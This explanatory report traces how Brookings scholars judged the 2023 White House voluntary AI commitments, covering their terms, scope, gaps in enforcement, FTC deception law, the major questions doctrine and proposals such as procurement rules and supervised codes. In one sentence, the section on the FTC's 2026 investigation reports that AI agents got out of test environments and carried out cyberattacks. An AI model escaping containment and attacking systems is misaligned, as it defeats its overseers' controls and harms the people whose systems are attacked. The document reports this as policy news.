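# Brookings scholars on the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

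## What the seven companies promised, and who at Brookings commented

On July 21, 2023, seven American AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would test, protect and describe their systems. The Biden administration brokered the commitments after meeting in May with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it consulted twenty other governments in the process. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, later discussed the commitments in articles and congressional testimony, mostly in passing while covering other subjects such as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

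The White House published two documents on the commitments. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is a fact sheet that names the seven companies and summarizes their promises for the public. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the full text and names no companies. The fact sheet is firmer in places, and only the full text includes the conditions under which the promises apply.

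### The eight commitments

The White House grouped the commitments under safety, security and trust. The first safety commitment concerns red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. Each company promised to develop a detailed red-teaming regime for all major public releases of new models, using independent experts as well as its own staff. The testers were to examine what a model can do when connected to tools or physical machinery, and whether it makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build or obtain, helps people find and exploit software flaws, can copy itself, or discriminates. The companies also promised research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and on making models harder to misuse.

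The White House described this in its fact sheet as testing "before their release." That phrase isn't in the commitment itself, and the idea appears only in the preamble, as a general duty to make products safe before selling them. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that the text doesn't specify how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model, or whether senior managers must see the results first. A company could test a model, find a serious problem and release it anyway without breaking the letter of the first commitment.

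The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to evade safeguards. Each company agreed to set up or join a forum for developing common standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework. The forum "can facilitate" information sharing, so the firm obligation is to belong to one and adopt shared standards through it. Five days after the announcement, as Ee and O'Brien noted, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a forum, the Frontier Model Forum, without the other three signatories.

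The third commitment, under security, protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to employees whose jobs require it, run a program for detecting insider threats, and store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitment covers theft and leaks but gives no guidance on when a company may publish its weights on purpose. Ee and O'Brien counted this among the most notable omissions because Meta had already released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant.

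The fourth commitment is to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses. A company can do this with bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty program. Weaknesses include unsafe model behavior as well as conventional security flaws.

The remaining four commitments concern trust. The fifth is to help people recognize AI-made sound and images, either by watermarking the content so that software can later identify it or by attaching a record of where it came from. The watermark or record should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. The companies also agreed to build tools for checking whether content came from their own systems. The commitment has wide exceptions. It exempts content that nobody would mistake for reality and the default voices of AI assistants, and it covers only systems introduced "after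 the watermarking system is developed," without setting a date for that. It also doesn't cover written text, although the fact sheet refers broadly to users knowing "when content is AI generated."

The sixth commitment calls for a public report on every significant new model release. The report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's performance limits, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if they judge that publishing them would be irresponsible. This is the easiest of the eight commitments for an outsider to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report.

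The last two commitments are much looser. The seventh is to prioritize research on the harms AI can do to society, including bias and loss of privacy. Under it, the companies also "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and to protecting children. The eighth is to develop advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats, and to support training for students and workers. Neither includes a budget, a project or a measure of success. A company could meet much of the eighth by continuing its existing business.

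### Which models, and for how long

Under a scope clause, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." The White House listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So the clause covered no model on the market on the day of the announcement. Five of the eight commitments refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope": red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports. Information sharing and the two broad commitments at the end have no such limit.

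The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means current as of July 2023, the commitments cover more and more models as the industry improves on GPT-4. If it means current when a new model is released, a company that trails its rivals could release a quite capable model without having to red-team it or report on it. The list of named models favors the fixed date. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, seems to use the same reading, since it describes the pledges as covering only the next generation of models.

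Under the second important clause, which covers duration, the companies "intend" to keep to the commitments until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" take over. An intention is weaker than an undertaking, and the text neither prohibits leaving early nor provides a procedure for it. It also does not specify whose regulations count. A federal law on red-teaming and public reporting would presumably end the corresponding pledges for an American company. It is unclear whether a state or European law would do so, and the text does not assign anyone to decide.

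### What the text leaves out

The commitments took effect immediately, according to the preamble, but none of the eight includes a deadline. The sixth commits the companies to report on their models, and the first adds that these reports should disclose each company's red-teaming and safety procedures. This provides some transparency, but no company has to tell the government or the public whether it is keeping the eight promises.

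The commitments do not provide for an auditor either. Independent experts take part in red-teaming, but the text does not name them, explain who picks them or give them any right to inspect a company. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press that day, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that the pledges did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The commitments also contain no penalties. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the announcement, but thought a company that broke a public promise might have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency.

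In the preamble, the White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations and wrote that managing the risks of AI would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. Companies could promise more on their own, and Microsoft did so the same day, when its president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing regime for highly capable models.

### The companies that joined later

On September 12, 2023, eight more companies signed up: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" when it announced the new signatories. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the White House's text for the second group, keeps the same eight headings but changes the terms beneath them.

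The September text covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, rather than the industry frontier used in the July text. This is stricter for a company well behind the frontier, since its next improved model is covered even if GPT-4 would outperform it. Other changes soften the terms by adding that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, that red-teaming and information sharing must fit with privacy law and existing contracts, and that testers need to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant" to the model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

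### Brookings and its commentators

Brookings is more than a century old, describes its research as nonpartisan, and takes no institutional position on the commitments. Every publication carries a notice that it represents only its authors' views. Much of its scholars' writing on technology comes from the Center for Technology Innovation, which runs TechTank, a commentary series and podcast. The podcast appears every two weeks, and its hosts interview researchers and policymakers. One episode, Turner Lee and Anderson's *What experts and the public think about AI* (2025), features a Pew Research Center director presenting a survey.

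Several of the companies that signed the commitments give money to Brookings, which publishes lists of its donors by gift size to comply with House of Representatives rules. The list for July to December 2022, in Brookings (2023), puts Microsoft in the top band, at $2 million or more. Google gave between $500,000 and $999,999, Meta between $250,000 and $499,999, and Salesforce between $50,000 and $99,999. For July to December 2025, Brookings (2026) puts Amazon.com and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, in the $500,000 to $999,999 band. A disclosure attached to one scholar's testimony describes Google, Meta and Microsoft as "general, unrestricted donors" and states that no donation influenced the findings. Unrestricted gifts do not pay for a particular article, but these are large enough to be relevant when weighing a Brookings scholar's verdict on these companies.

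That testimony came from Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation and co-hosts TechTank. She appeared as the minority's witness before a House subcommittee on March 21, 2024. The hearing's title, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024), suggests that the majority was critical of the administration's approach. In *How the White House Executive Order on AI ensures an effective governance regime*, Turner Lee (2024) summarized the commitments and cautioned that watermarking "is not a foolproof strategy." She also told members that the September companies had agreed to "these same terms," although the text under the shared headings differs slightly.

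Tom Wheeler and Blair Levin both have backgrounds in communications regulation. Wheeler, a visiting fellow, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and earlier ran the trade associations of the cable and cellular industries. His Brookings page, *Tom Wheeler*, also lists current consulting work. In September 2023, he and another FCC veteran wrote *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* for Brookings, on the legal obstacles to regulating AI and enforcing the commitments. Levin was the FCC's chief of staff from 1993 to 1997. He is an analyst at New Street Research, an equity research firm, and Brookings lists him as a former nonresident senior fellow. Unlike most of their colleagues, Wheeler and Levin (2024) directly addressed the gaps in the voluntary commitments, in *With AI, we need both competition and safety*.

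Four others contributed short entries to *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises*, a Brookings collection on the 2023 executive order. Mark MacCarthy, who writes on technology regulation, complained that the order relied too much on voluntary measures outside national security. Joseph Keller mentioned the commitments by name and wanted the industry to add a pledge on AI's environmental impact. John Villasenor, by contrast, objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel reports from developers of large models. Darrell West, Turner Lee's co-host on TechTank, welcomed the order as long overdue but thought it did too little about disinformation.

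In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Andrew Wyckoff and three co-authors, including Kerry and Meltzer, favored coordinating governments' oversight of AI through a network of overlapping bodies rather than a single global one.

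## Whether the scholars saw a real start or a stand-in for law

The Brookings scholars who discussed the 2023 commitments in the first eight months after their announcement mostly considered them a reasonable start that needed legislation behind it. The evidence for this view is scattered across remarks in articles and events about other topics. TechTank seems to have run no article or episode devoted to the commitments in the summer of 2023. The closest was a podcast episode that September, Turner Lee and Lieu's *California Congressman Ted Lieu talks about the state of AI governance* (2023), about the Democratic congressman's bill for a national commission on AI. According to its written introduction, the commitments "may not go far enough" for civil society and academic experts.

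Lieu had also spoken eleven days earlier at a Brookings webinar, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The moderator, Anton Korinek, an economist and nonresident fellow at Brookings, worried that the government could see very little of the most advanced AI work. He said the companies had recently agreed to keep the administration informed, but on a "completely voluntary" basis. He asked Lieu whether Congress should make companies register their most advanced systems, and whether the government should track who holds the best chips. Lieu was open to the idea but doubted it would add much, since so few companies could train such models that everyone already knew who they were. Korinek's description of the agreement was generous, because the companies had promised only to "work toward" sharing information about risks, which is much less than keeping the government informed about models in development.

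Much of the other commentary concerns the October 2023 executive order and is easy to mistake for a verdict on the commitments. Of the fourteen scholars who contributed to the Brookings collection on the order, only Andrew Wyckoff and Joseph Keller mentioned the July commitments.

### Turner Lee's case for a start

Turner Lee made the fullest case for the commitments in her March 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee. The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, had opened the hearing by calling the order's use of emergency powers an overreach and probably illegal. Turner Lee answered that the order followed a long build-up. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles on matters such as privacy and algorithmic discrimination. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary framework for managing AI risk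 in January 2023, and the companies made their commitments in July. She called this a "whole of government" approach and, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript, told members that she regarded these efforts as "preparation" rather than overreach.

The commitments helped her argument because they were the only step in the sequence that the companies took themselves. She wrote that their participation suggested the federal government was "not necessarily acting alone." In her oral statement, she added that the companies were willing to look at their own business models and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do.

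A signature is fairly weak evidence of that willingness, and Turner Lee gave only one example of follow-through. Google, Adobe, Intel and Microsoft had joined a coalition to develop watermarking technology, and she told the subcommittee that their joint work was the most notable advance so far. But Intel had not signed the commitments, so the commitments can't fully explain the coalition. Turner Lee was also more cautious about watermarking in her written testimony than in her speech.

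Speed is a better argument for the commitments, though Turner Lee gave it little emphasis. The White House reached its agreement less than three months after meeting the chief executives. Lieu told the Brookings audience that he had spent more than two years working out a single bill on facial recognition with the people it affected. He thought Congress could not legislate for each harmful use of AI one at a time. If that is right, a voluntary agreement was about the only thing the government could have had in place that summer.

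Turner Lee urged Congress to act quickly and never suggested that the commitments should stay voluntary. She warned that otherwise the states and China would set the rules. Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) had made the same argument two months earlier in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*. They described the administration's actions as building blocks for legislation and pointed out that the resulting standards were enforceable only on federal agencies. Without Congress, they wrote, the order's non-binding guidelines might remain "toothless and transitory."

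### From the commitments to the executive order

The executive order is the strongest evidence that the commitments led to further action. Wyckoff, writing for the Brookings collection within days of the order's release, saw the order as a move towards "implementing the voluntary agreement" that the White House had reached with the companies that summer. He did not say which parts of the agreement he meant, so the claim needs checking against the order's text.

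President Biden signed the executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its 111 pages were organized around eight principles, including safety standards, privacy, civil rights, support for workers, and the government's own use of AI. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on Mace's subcommittee, counted more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal agencies. Two days after the signing, the Office of Management and Budget published draft guidance under which each agency would publish an AI strategy, assess the impact of its systems, and appoint a chief AI officer.

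The order placed far fewer duties on private companies. The main ones rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defense. They applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models," the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department their training plans, their safety test results, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

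The reporting threshold for models was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another witness at the March 2024 hearing, understood that no model had reached it when the order came out. He had heard, though, that the government still asked some companies for information in December. The scope clause of the July commitments also left out every model then on the market.

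At least three of the eight commitments reappeared in the order in some form. The companies had promised to red-team their models and publish reports. The order required the largest developers to give their test results to the government and told NIST to write standards for the tests. The companies had also promised to keep model weights secure, and the order required reports on the security measures. On watermarking, the order told the Commerce Department to develop standards, but private companies could ignore them.

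"Implementing" fairly describes what the order did about testing and weight security, but it is too strong for watermarking. Wyckoff was more interested in international coordination. He noted that the G7 group of large democracies had issued a code of conduct for AI developers on the same day, with many of the same elements, and he wanted governments to focus on making sure companies complied with such principles. He did not say whether he thought the seven companies were keeping their July promises.

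### The scholars who wanted more than voluntary measures

Mark MacCarthy thought the same order required too little of companies. He accepted that its Defense Production Act reporting requirement had force, since an administration official had warned that the Justice Department would go to court over it if necessary. Outside national security, he wrote in the Brookings collection, the order was "pretty slim pickings." It directed agency after agency to write standards and best practices for things like watermarking, which companies were free to ignore, "as if these optional measures are all that is needed."

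MacCarthy wanted Congress to give existing agencies more power, not create a new AI regulator. He praised the order for not creating one, arguing that the risks of AI show up in particular uses that specialized agencies already understand. His entry never mentions the July commitments. It is reasonable to infer from what he wrote about the order that he would have found them inadequate too, because a company was as free to ignore them as it was to ignore a best practice from the Commerce Department.

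His later writing strengthens the inference. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argued that governance "must move beyond voluntary frameworks" and described exclusive self-regulation as somewhere between naivety and hubris. By then MacCarthy wanted every frontier model to have a government license, granted only after an independent audit, which is much more demanding than anything in his 2023 entry.

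Among the order's critics, only Tom Wheeler had also written about the commitments, and he liked both. In the September 2023 Brookings article, he and his co-author counted the commitments among the reasons for optimism about federal AI policy. They described the Federal Trade Commission as charged with enforcing the commitments, although the commitments do not assign it that job. They also supported bills to create an expert agency for digital technology, so they evidently saw no conflict between accepting the pledges and asking for a regulator.

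About eight weeks later, Wheeler praised the order's speed and ambition. He called it a sharp break from decades of leaving technology companies alone, and considered its reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act the most consequential part. "But it isn't enough," he wrote. He argued that the president had used up his power to compel, so the rest of the order offered guidance and standards where enforceable requirements were needed. Only Congress could supply those. Wheeler also warned that the next president could overturn the order "with the stroke of a pen," as President Trump did in January 2025. The commitments were even less secure in one respect, since a company could abandon them at any time.

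Darrell West's complaint was narrower. He expected a flood of fake videos and false stories in the 2024 elections and thought the order would do little to stop it. The order directed agencies to authenticate official content with watermarks but could not cover content from outside the government or from abroad. West wanted Congress to require disclosure of AI-generated material in campaign communications.

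The companies also promised to watermark sound and images, which West did not discuss, and that promise has much the same weakness. A signatory can mark only what its own tools produce, so someone running a disinformation campaign can use a tool from a company that made no promise, or an open model with the marking removed. A disclosure law would at least bind American campaigns that use such material, whichever tool made it, though it would do little about operators overseas.

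### Villasenor's objection to compulsion

John Villasenor thought the order compelled too much. He welcomed its plans for research institutes and easier visas for AI experts, but he had two objections to its use of the Defense Production Act, one of them legal. Congress had passed that law to help the country produce what it needed for national security, but the administration was using it to build what he called a comprehensive new regulatory framework for companies developing large models.

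Villasenor's other objection was about security. The Commerce Department would hold records of where the largest computing clusters were, who possessed the most powerful models and how they guarded them. He called these records "a target list" for any adversary planning espionage or a cyberattack, and he had little confidence that the government could keep them safe.

Mace quoted that warning at the March 2024 hearing, where Turner Lee was a witness for the other side. Mace then asked the panel whether the Commerce Department could be trusted to keep the data from China. Two witnesses said no, a third spoke of the need for better cybersecurity, and Turner Lee said yes. Turner Lee partly conceded the objection to using the Defense Production Act, explaining that the administration had turned to it because Congress had not acted and that the problem would go away if Congress legislated.

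That is a good answer to the legal objection, which concerns the choice of statute. It does not answer the security objection, because a reporting law passed by Congress would create the same database. The commitments had an advantage here because they asked companies to protect their weights without requiring anyone to collect the details in one place, but this left the government with no way of knowing how good the protection was. Villasenor did not mention the commitments, so it would be wrong to count him as a supporter of self-regulation.

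### Did the pledges let bills die?

Some people in Washington suspected that the commitments would take the place of legislation. Three days after the announcement, Axios reported that voluntary promises had long been a tactic for heading off laws that technology companies disliked. In the pattern it described, lawmakers propose a bill, the companies make a new promise to show they can manage the problem themselves, and the bill dies. Axios cited earlier efforts to regulate digital political advertising, online privacy and content moderation.

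The three senators in the article thought the pledges were too weak, but none is quoted as predicting that they would kill a bill. Richard Blumenthal called the commitments "a sound start" but insufficient without new laws. Amy Klobuchar was glad to have them and wanted Congress to act as well. She had reason to be wary because she had fought for a bill on transparency in online political ads before the social media platforms introduced their own measures. Mark Warner asked Biden to extend the commitments to more kinds of AI products, while acknowledging that Congress was responsible for making law.

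The Brookings scholars held a view close to that of these senators. Korinek, Wheeler, Turner Lee and Malamud all discussed the commitments and also called for binding rules. None of them, and no one in the collection on the executive order, argued that the commitments would get in the way of such rules. MacCarthy's remark about optional measures comes closest to that argument, but he was criticizing the administration's instructions to its own agencies. In January 2024, Turner Lee and Malamud blamed Congress for the lack of legislation.

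The scholars may not have considered the question, so their silence doesn't settle it. The social media precedents are suggestive, but Axios also attributed those failures to party disputes, indifferent leaders and heavy lobbying, and it gave no way to tell how much the promises contributed. It also noted that AI was different because most of the companies had accepted that some regulation was coming and were trying to influence its contents.

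Congress's later actions give the theory little support. In October 2023, three months after the companies promised to mark AI-made sound and images, a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced the AI Labeling Act, which would have made developers put clear notices on AI-generated content. They plainly did not think the pledge had settled the matter. Congress was also passing very few laws on any subject. At the March 2024 hearing, Connolly counted 31 since the start of the Congress. Half of them named post offices, and none was among the 28 AI bills that another witness had mentioned. In her opening case for going slowly, Mace cited existing laws, competition with China and the danger of stifling innovation, but not the commitments. The commitments could still have had an effect that nobody recorded, for example if a senator thought of writing a red-teaming bill in August 2023 but decided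 that the White House was already handling the issue.

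## The accountability gaps and the proposed remedies

### Enforcing a voluntary promise

The September 2023 Brookings article on AI and the Supreme Court described the FTC as "charged with enforcing" the commitments. Tom Wheeler wrote it with Blair Levin, and the Benton Institute includes it on a page of Levin's writing. They therefore wrote both of the Brookings articles that go furthest into accountability.

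Their description goes too far, since the White House gave the agency no such job. VentureBeat went too far the other way by saying that the commitments "of course, are not enforceable." The truth is between the two and depends on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary on the announcement, explains how the FTC can use Section 5 against a company that breaks its pledge. A deception case starts with a public statement, and a blog post or public event counts as much as a privacy policy. Senior people from all seven companies affirmed the commitments at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also wrote about them on their websites. The FTC then asks what a reasonable consumer would take the statement to mean, considering its implications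 and "net impression" as well as its literal words. If the company's conduct doesn't match that impression, the statement was misleading. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose. A first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine, and fines follow if the company later violates the order.

If a signatory released a model far stronger than GPT-4 and published no report on its safety tests, it would visibly break a public and fairly specific promise. Its lawyers might point to the scope clause, or argue that the companies only "intend" to keep the commitments in force. The net impression test helps the FTC, because an ordinary person who heard that companies had promised to test and report would not expect much fine print. Materiality might be harder to prove. The FTC could do almost nothing with the promise to prioritize research on social harms, since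 it's hard to show that a company failed to prioritize something.

The FTC has brought similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programs for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States, and against others that misstated their compliance with the advertising industry's own code. But a program with defined terms is easier to enforce than most of the eight commitments. Kelley Drye also conceded that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested the approach in fewer cases than the FTC has brought.

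An unnamed FTC official told the Washington Post that departures from the pledges might count as deceptive. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023) objected to the whole idea in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, a commentary from the conservative Hudson Institute. They asked how the agency could enforce an agreement to which it was not a party, on a subject that Congress had never told it to regulate. They also asked whether companies that hadn't signed could be liable.

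The objection is wrong because the FTC would be alleging deception, not breach of contract. The FTC isn't a party to companies' privacy policies either, and it has brought hundreds of cases over them. A company that never signed the commitments can't have broken them. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner made a stronger point when they cited the Post on the pledges' broad language and lack of deadlines.

Section 5 has another limit, which neither side raised. A deception case punishes a company for misleading people but does not require it to keep making the promise. A signatory that openly withdrew from the commitments and then stopped red-teaming would probably be safe from a deception claim over its later models.

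### The major questions doctrine

Wheeler and Levin feared that the courts would use the major questions doctrine to block the FTC even where it had a good case. Under this Supreme Court doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance.

The Court set out the doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA in June 2022. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan would have required existing power plants to shift how they generated electricity, in practice away from coal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that required it to identify the "best system of emission reduction." The Court held that these words were too general to support such a large change to the industry. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, the Court said that an agency in such a case needs more than "a merely plausible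 textual basis" for its action. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that Congress writes broad laws so that agencies can deal with new and large problems.

It was unclear how far the doctrine extended. The majority reserved it for "extraordinary cases," while Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a separate opinion that it might apply whenever a decision affected a significant part of the economy or required billions of dollars in private spending. Wheeler and Levin expected that many decisions of a new digital regulator would meet Gorsuch's test, and they thought "any FTC enforcement" of the commitments was vulnerable for the same reason. They also expected the uncertainty to discourage investment in the companies most willing to meet higher standards.

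Their argument about a new regulator was good, but their argument about the FTC was much weaker. In West Virginia, the EPA was using a vague phrase to set policy for an industry, whereas in a deception case the FTC applies an express ban to one company's statements, as it has done for decades. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, a California Law Review article critical of the doctrine, describes it as a test for an agency's "rule" in a major case. American Action Forum's *Major Questions Doctrine and the Impact on Biden's Technology Priorities* likewise treats it as a problem for FTC rulemaking. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, in remarks reproduced by the John Locke Foundation, thought it unlikely to affect most agencies' day-to-day work.

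But the doctrine extends beyond formal rules. In February 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down tariffs that President Trump had imposed by executive order under an emergency powers law. Three conservative justices found that the tariffs violated the doctrine, according to *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026). So an FTC case could still run into trouble if the agency asked for too much. An order to stop making false claims about red-teaming would be routine. But if the FTC argued that releasing any powerful model without red-teaming was "unfair," it would be setting safety policy for the whole industry under a very general word, much as the EPA did.

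Wheeler and Levin expressed the hope, "with heavy irony," that the major questions doctrine was only a partisan excuse for striking down Democratic policies. In the tariff ruling, some conservative justices applied it to a Republican president. But they were only half of the majority, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous."

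### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC eventually investigated two of the original signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), and the agency confirmed it on September 30. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

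On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before possible litigation. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). They asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). It also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.

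Neither of Curi's reports mentions the 2023 commitments. The legal basis is the FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which does not depend on the commitments. But the agency's interest in marketing materials suggests that it is comparing what the companies told the public with what they did, which is the method Kelley Drye described. The commitments could be used as evidence in such a case, alongside many later and more detailed promises.

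The investigation therefore only weakly supports the claim that the FTC was charged with enforcing the commitments. It also hasn't tested Wheeler and Levin's fear about the courts, because the agency has only asked for information. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models. An order to change model design would give the company a stronger argument under the major questions doctrine than an order about advertising would.

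Kelley Drye had also pointed out that the states have almost identical powers. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Buying only from companies that keep their word

Wheeler and Levin considered asking Congress to write a law so explicit that no court could apply the major questions doctrine to it, but they doubted such a law could pass. Both had worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Justice Antonin Scalia called a "model of ambiguity," and in their experience its ambiguity won the votes.

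The Brookings scholars preferred that governments use their buying power. Federal, state and local governments would announce they would buy AI services only from companies that adhered to the commitments. Governments are the dominant buyers in fields such as defense and education, so investors would have a reason to favor companies that complied. Governments would also bring together other large buyers to set up a ratings agency, which would check whether products met minimum standards and help buyers find the ones that performed best while protecting users.

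The ratings agency is the better half of the proposal because it would supply the auditor that the commitments lack. The procurement rule can't work without one, since officials have no way to reject a company if its own word is the only evidence of compliance. The commitments would also need rewriting before anyone could rate companies against them, because an inspector can't pass or fail a company on "prioritizing" research. Even then, the rule would have little effect on a company that gives its models away and sells little to governments.

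Wheeler and Levin were a little optimistic in thinking it would be difficult for the Supreme Court to interfere with government purchasing. In December 2022, a federal appeals court had applied the major questions doctrine to President Biden's requirement that federal contractors have their workers vaccinated. A rule about the safety of the product being bought would still be easier to defend than one about the health of the seller's staff.

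The 2023 executive order took a small step in this direction. Cameron Kerry, in the Brookings collection on the order, expected its standards for agencies to carry over to their contractors. In July 2025, President Trump used federal purchasing for a quite different purpose, telling agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." His order sets the type of buying rule Wheeler and Levin had in mind, but leaves out the commitments. It also shows a weakness in their plan, since a new president can easily change the conditions.

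### The weakest link and the supervised code

Wheeler and Levin returned to accountability in July 2024. Their article's summary refers to gaps in "voluntary commitments," but the body discusses voluntary codes in general and never names the 2023 commitments. Its example is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 pledge whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican. Since Microsoft and IBM also signed the White House commitments, it is fair to apply the criticism to those commitments too, though Wheeler and Levin didn't do so themselves.

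Wheeler and Levin found two root problems with voluntary codes. Nobody enforces them, and a code is "only as good as its weakest link." They took the second idea from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs just one badly protected machine to get into a network. Without standards that apply to everyone, they expected a race to the bottom in which careless companies profit and the rest of society bears the harm.

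The analogy fits some AI risks better than others. If one developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, the precautions of sixteen signatories protect nobody. But a company that tests its model for discrimination helps its own users whatever its rivals do, so a partial code can still do some good. The analogy also creates a difficulty for the proposed remedy, because an American code would not bind developers in China or elsewhere.

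That remedy is a supervised code, meaning rules written by an industry and enforced under a government agency's supervision. First, companies and civil society would write standards together through a supervised process and update them as the technology changed. Second, the market would reward companies that did better than the minimum. Third, continuing oversight would include penalties for unacceptable behavior and enough transparency for audits. Wheeler and Levin wanted the government to act "less as a dictator of practices" and more as an overseer of standards.

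The Brookings scholars offered several precedents, with about a sentence on each. One was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another was the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is especially relevant to the AI commitments because its standards for preventing blackouts were voluntary for decades. In August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated those standards. Congress made them mandatory in a 2005 law.

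Under that law, industry experts draft a standard and the industry votes on it. NERC then submits it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC can approve the standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a problem the industry has neglected, but it does not write standards itself. An approved standard binds the companies that own or run the high-voltage grid, including those that voted against it. NERC and its regional partners audit these companies and can fine them, subject to FERC's review.

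Applying this approach to AI would address both faults Wheeler and Levin identified. Developers would still write the red-teaming standard, which makes sense because they have so much of the expertise, but a company could not escape it by declining to sign. There are two large obstacles. First, NERC got its powers from Congress, so a supervised code is a route to legislation but can't replace it. Second, AI researchers have not agreed on which test results would show that a model is safe, whereas electrical engineers know a good deal about what keeps a grid running. A mandatory standard written too early might only require companies to run tests that reveal little.

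The commitments also raise an antitrust problem, which was the article's main subject. When rivals meet to agree on safety standards, they could also agree on prices or on keeping newcomers out. The companies committed to sharing information about risks, but the commitments do not specify how to do so without breaking competition law. Wheeler and Levin pointed to a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that sharing technical information about cyberthreats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They wanted similar guidance for AI safety while the two agencies continued investigating AI partnerships. This is the most practical of their proposals because it needs neither Congress nor a new institution.

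In September 2026, the Trump administration adopted only one element of the supervised code. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord at the White House. Each company is to hire an independent external auditor to check its internal controls, and a committee of its board will review the auditor's reports. But Trump called the accord "morally binding," and its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The auditors will check each company's own controls without a common standard approved by a government agency.

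### Environmental reporting

The commitments also left out some subjects entirely. Kelley Drye noted that they didn't cover the data companies use to train their models. Joseph Keller raised environmental concerns in his entry for the Brookings collection. The commitments mention climate change only as a problem AI might help solve, and the companies promised nothing about the energy and water their own systems consume.

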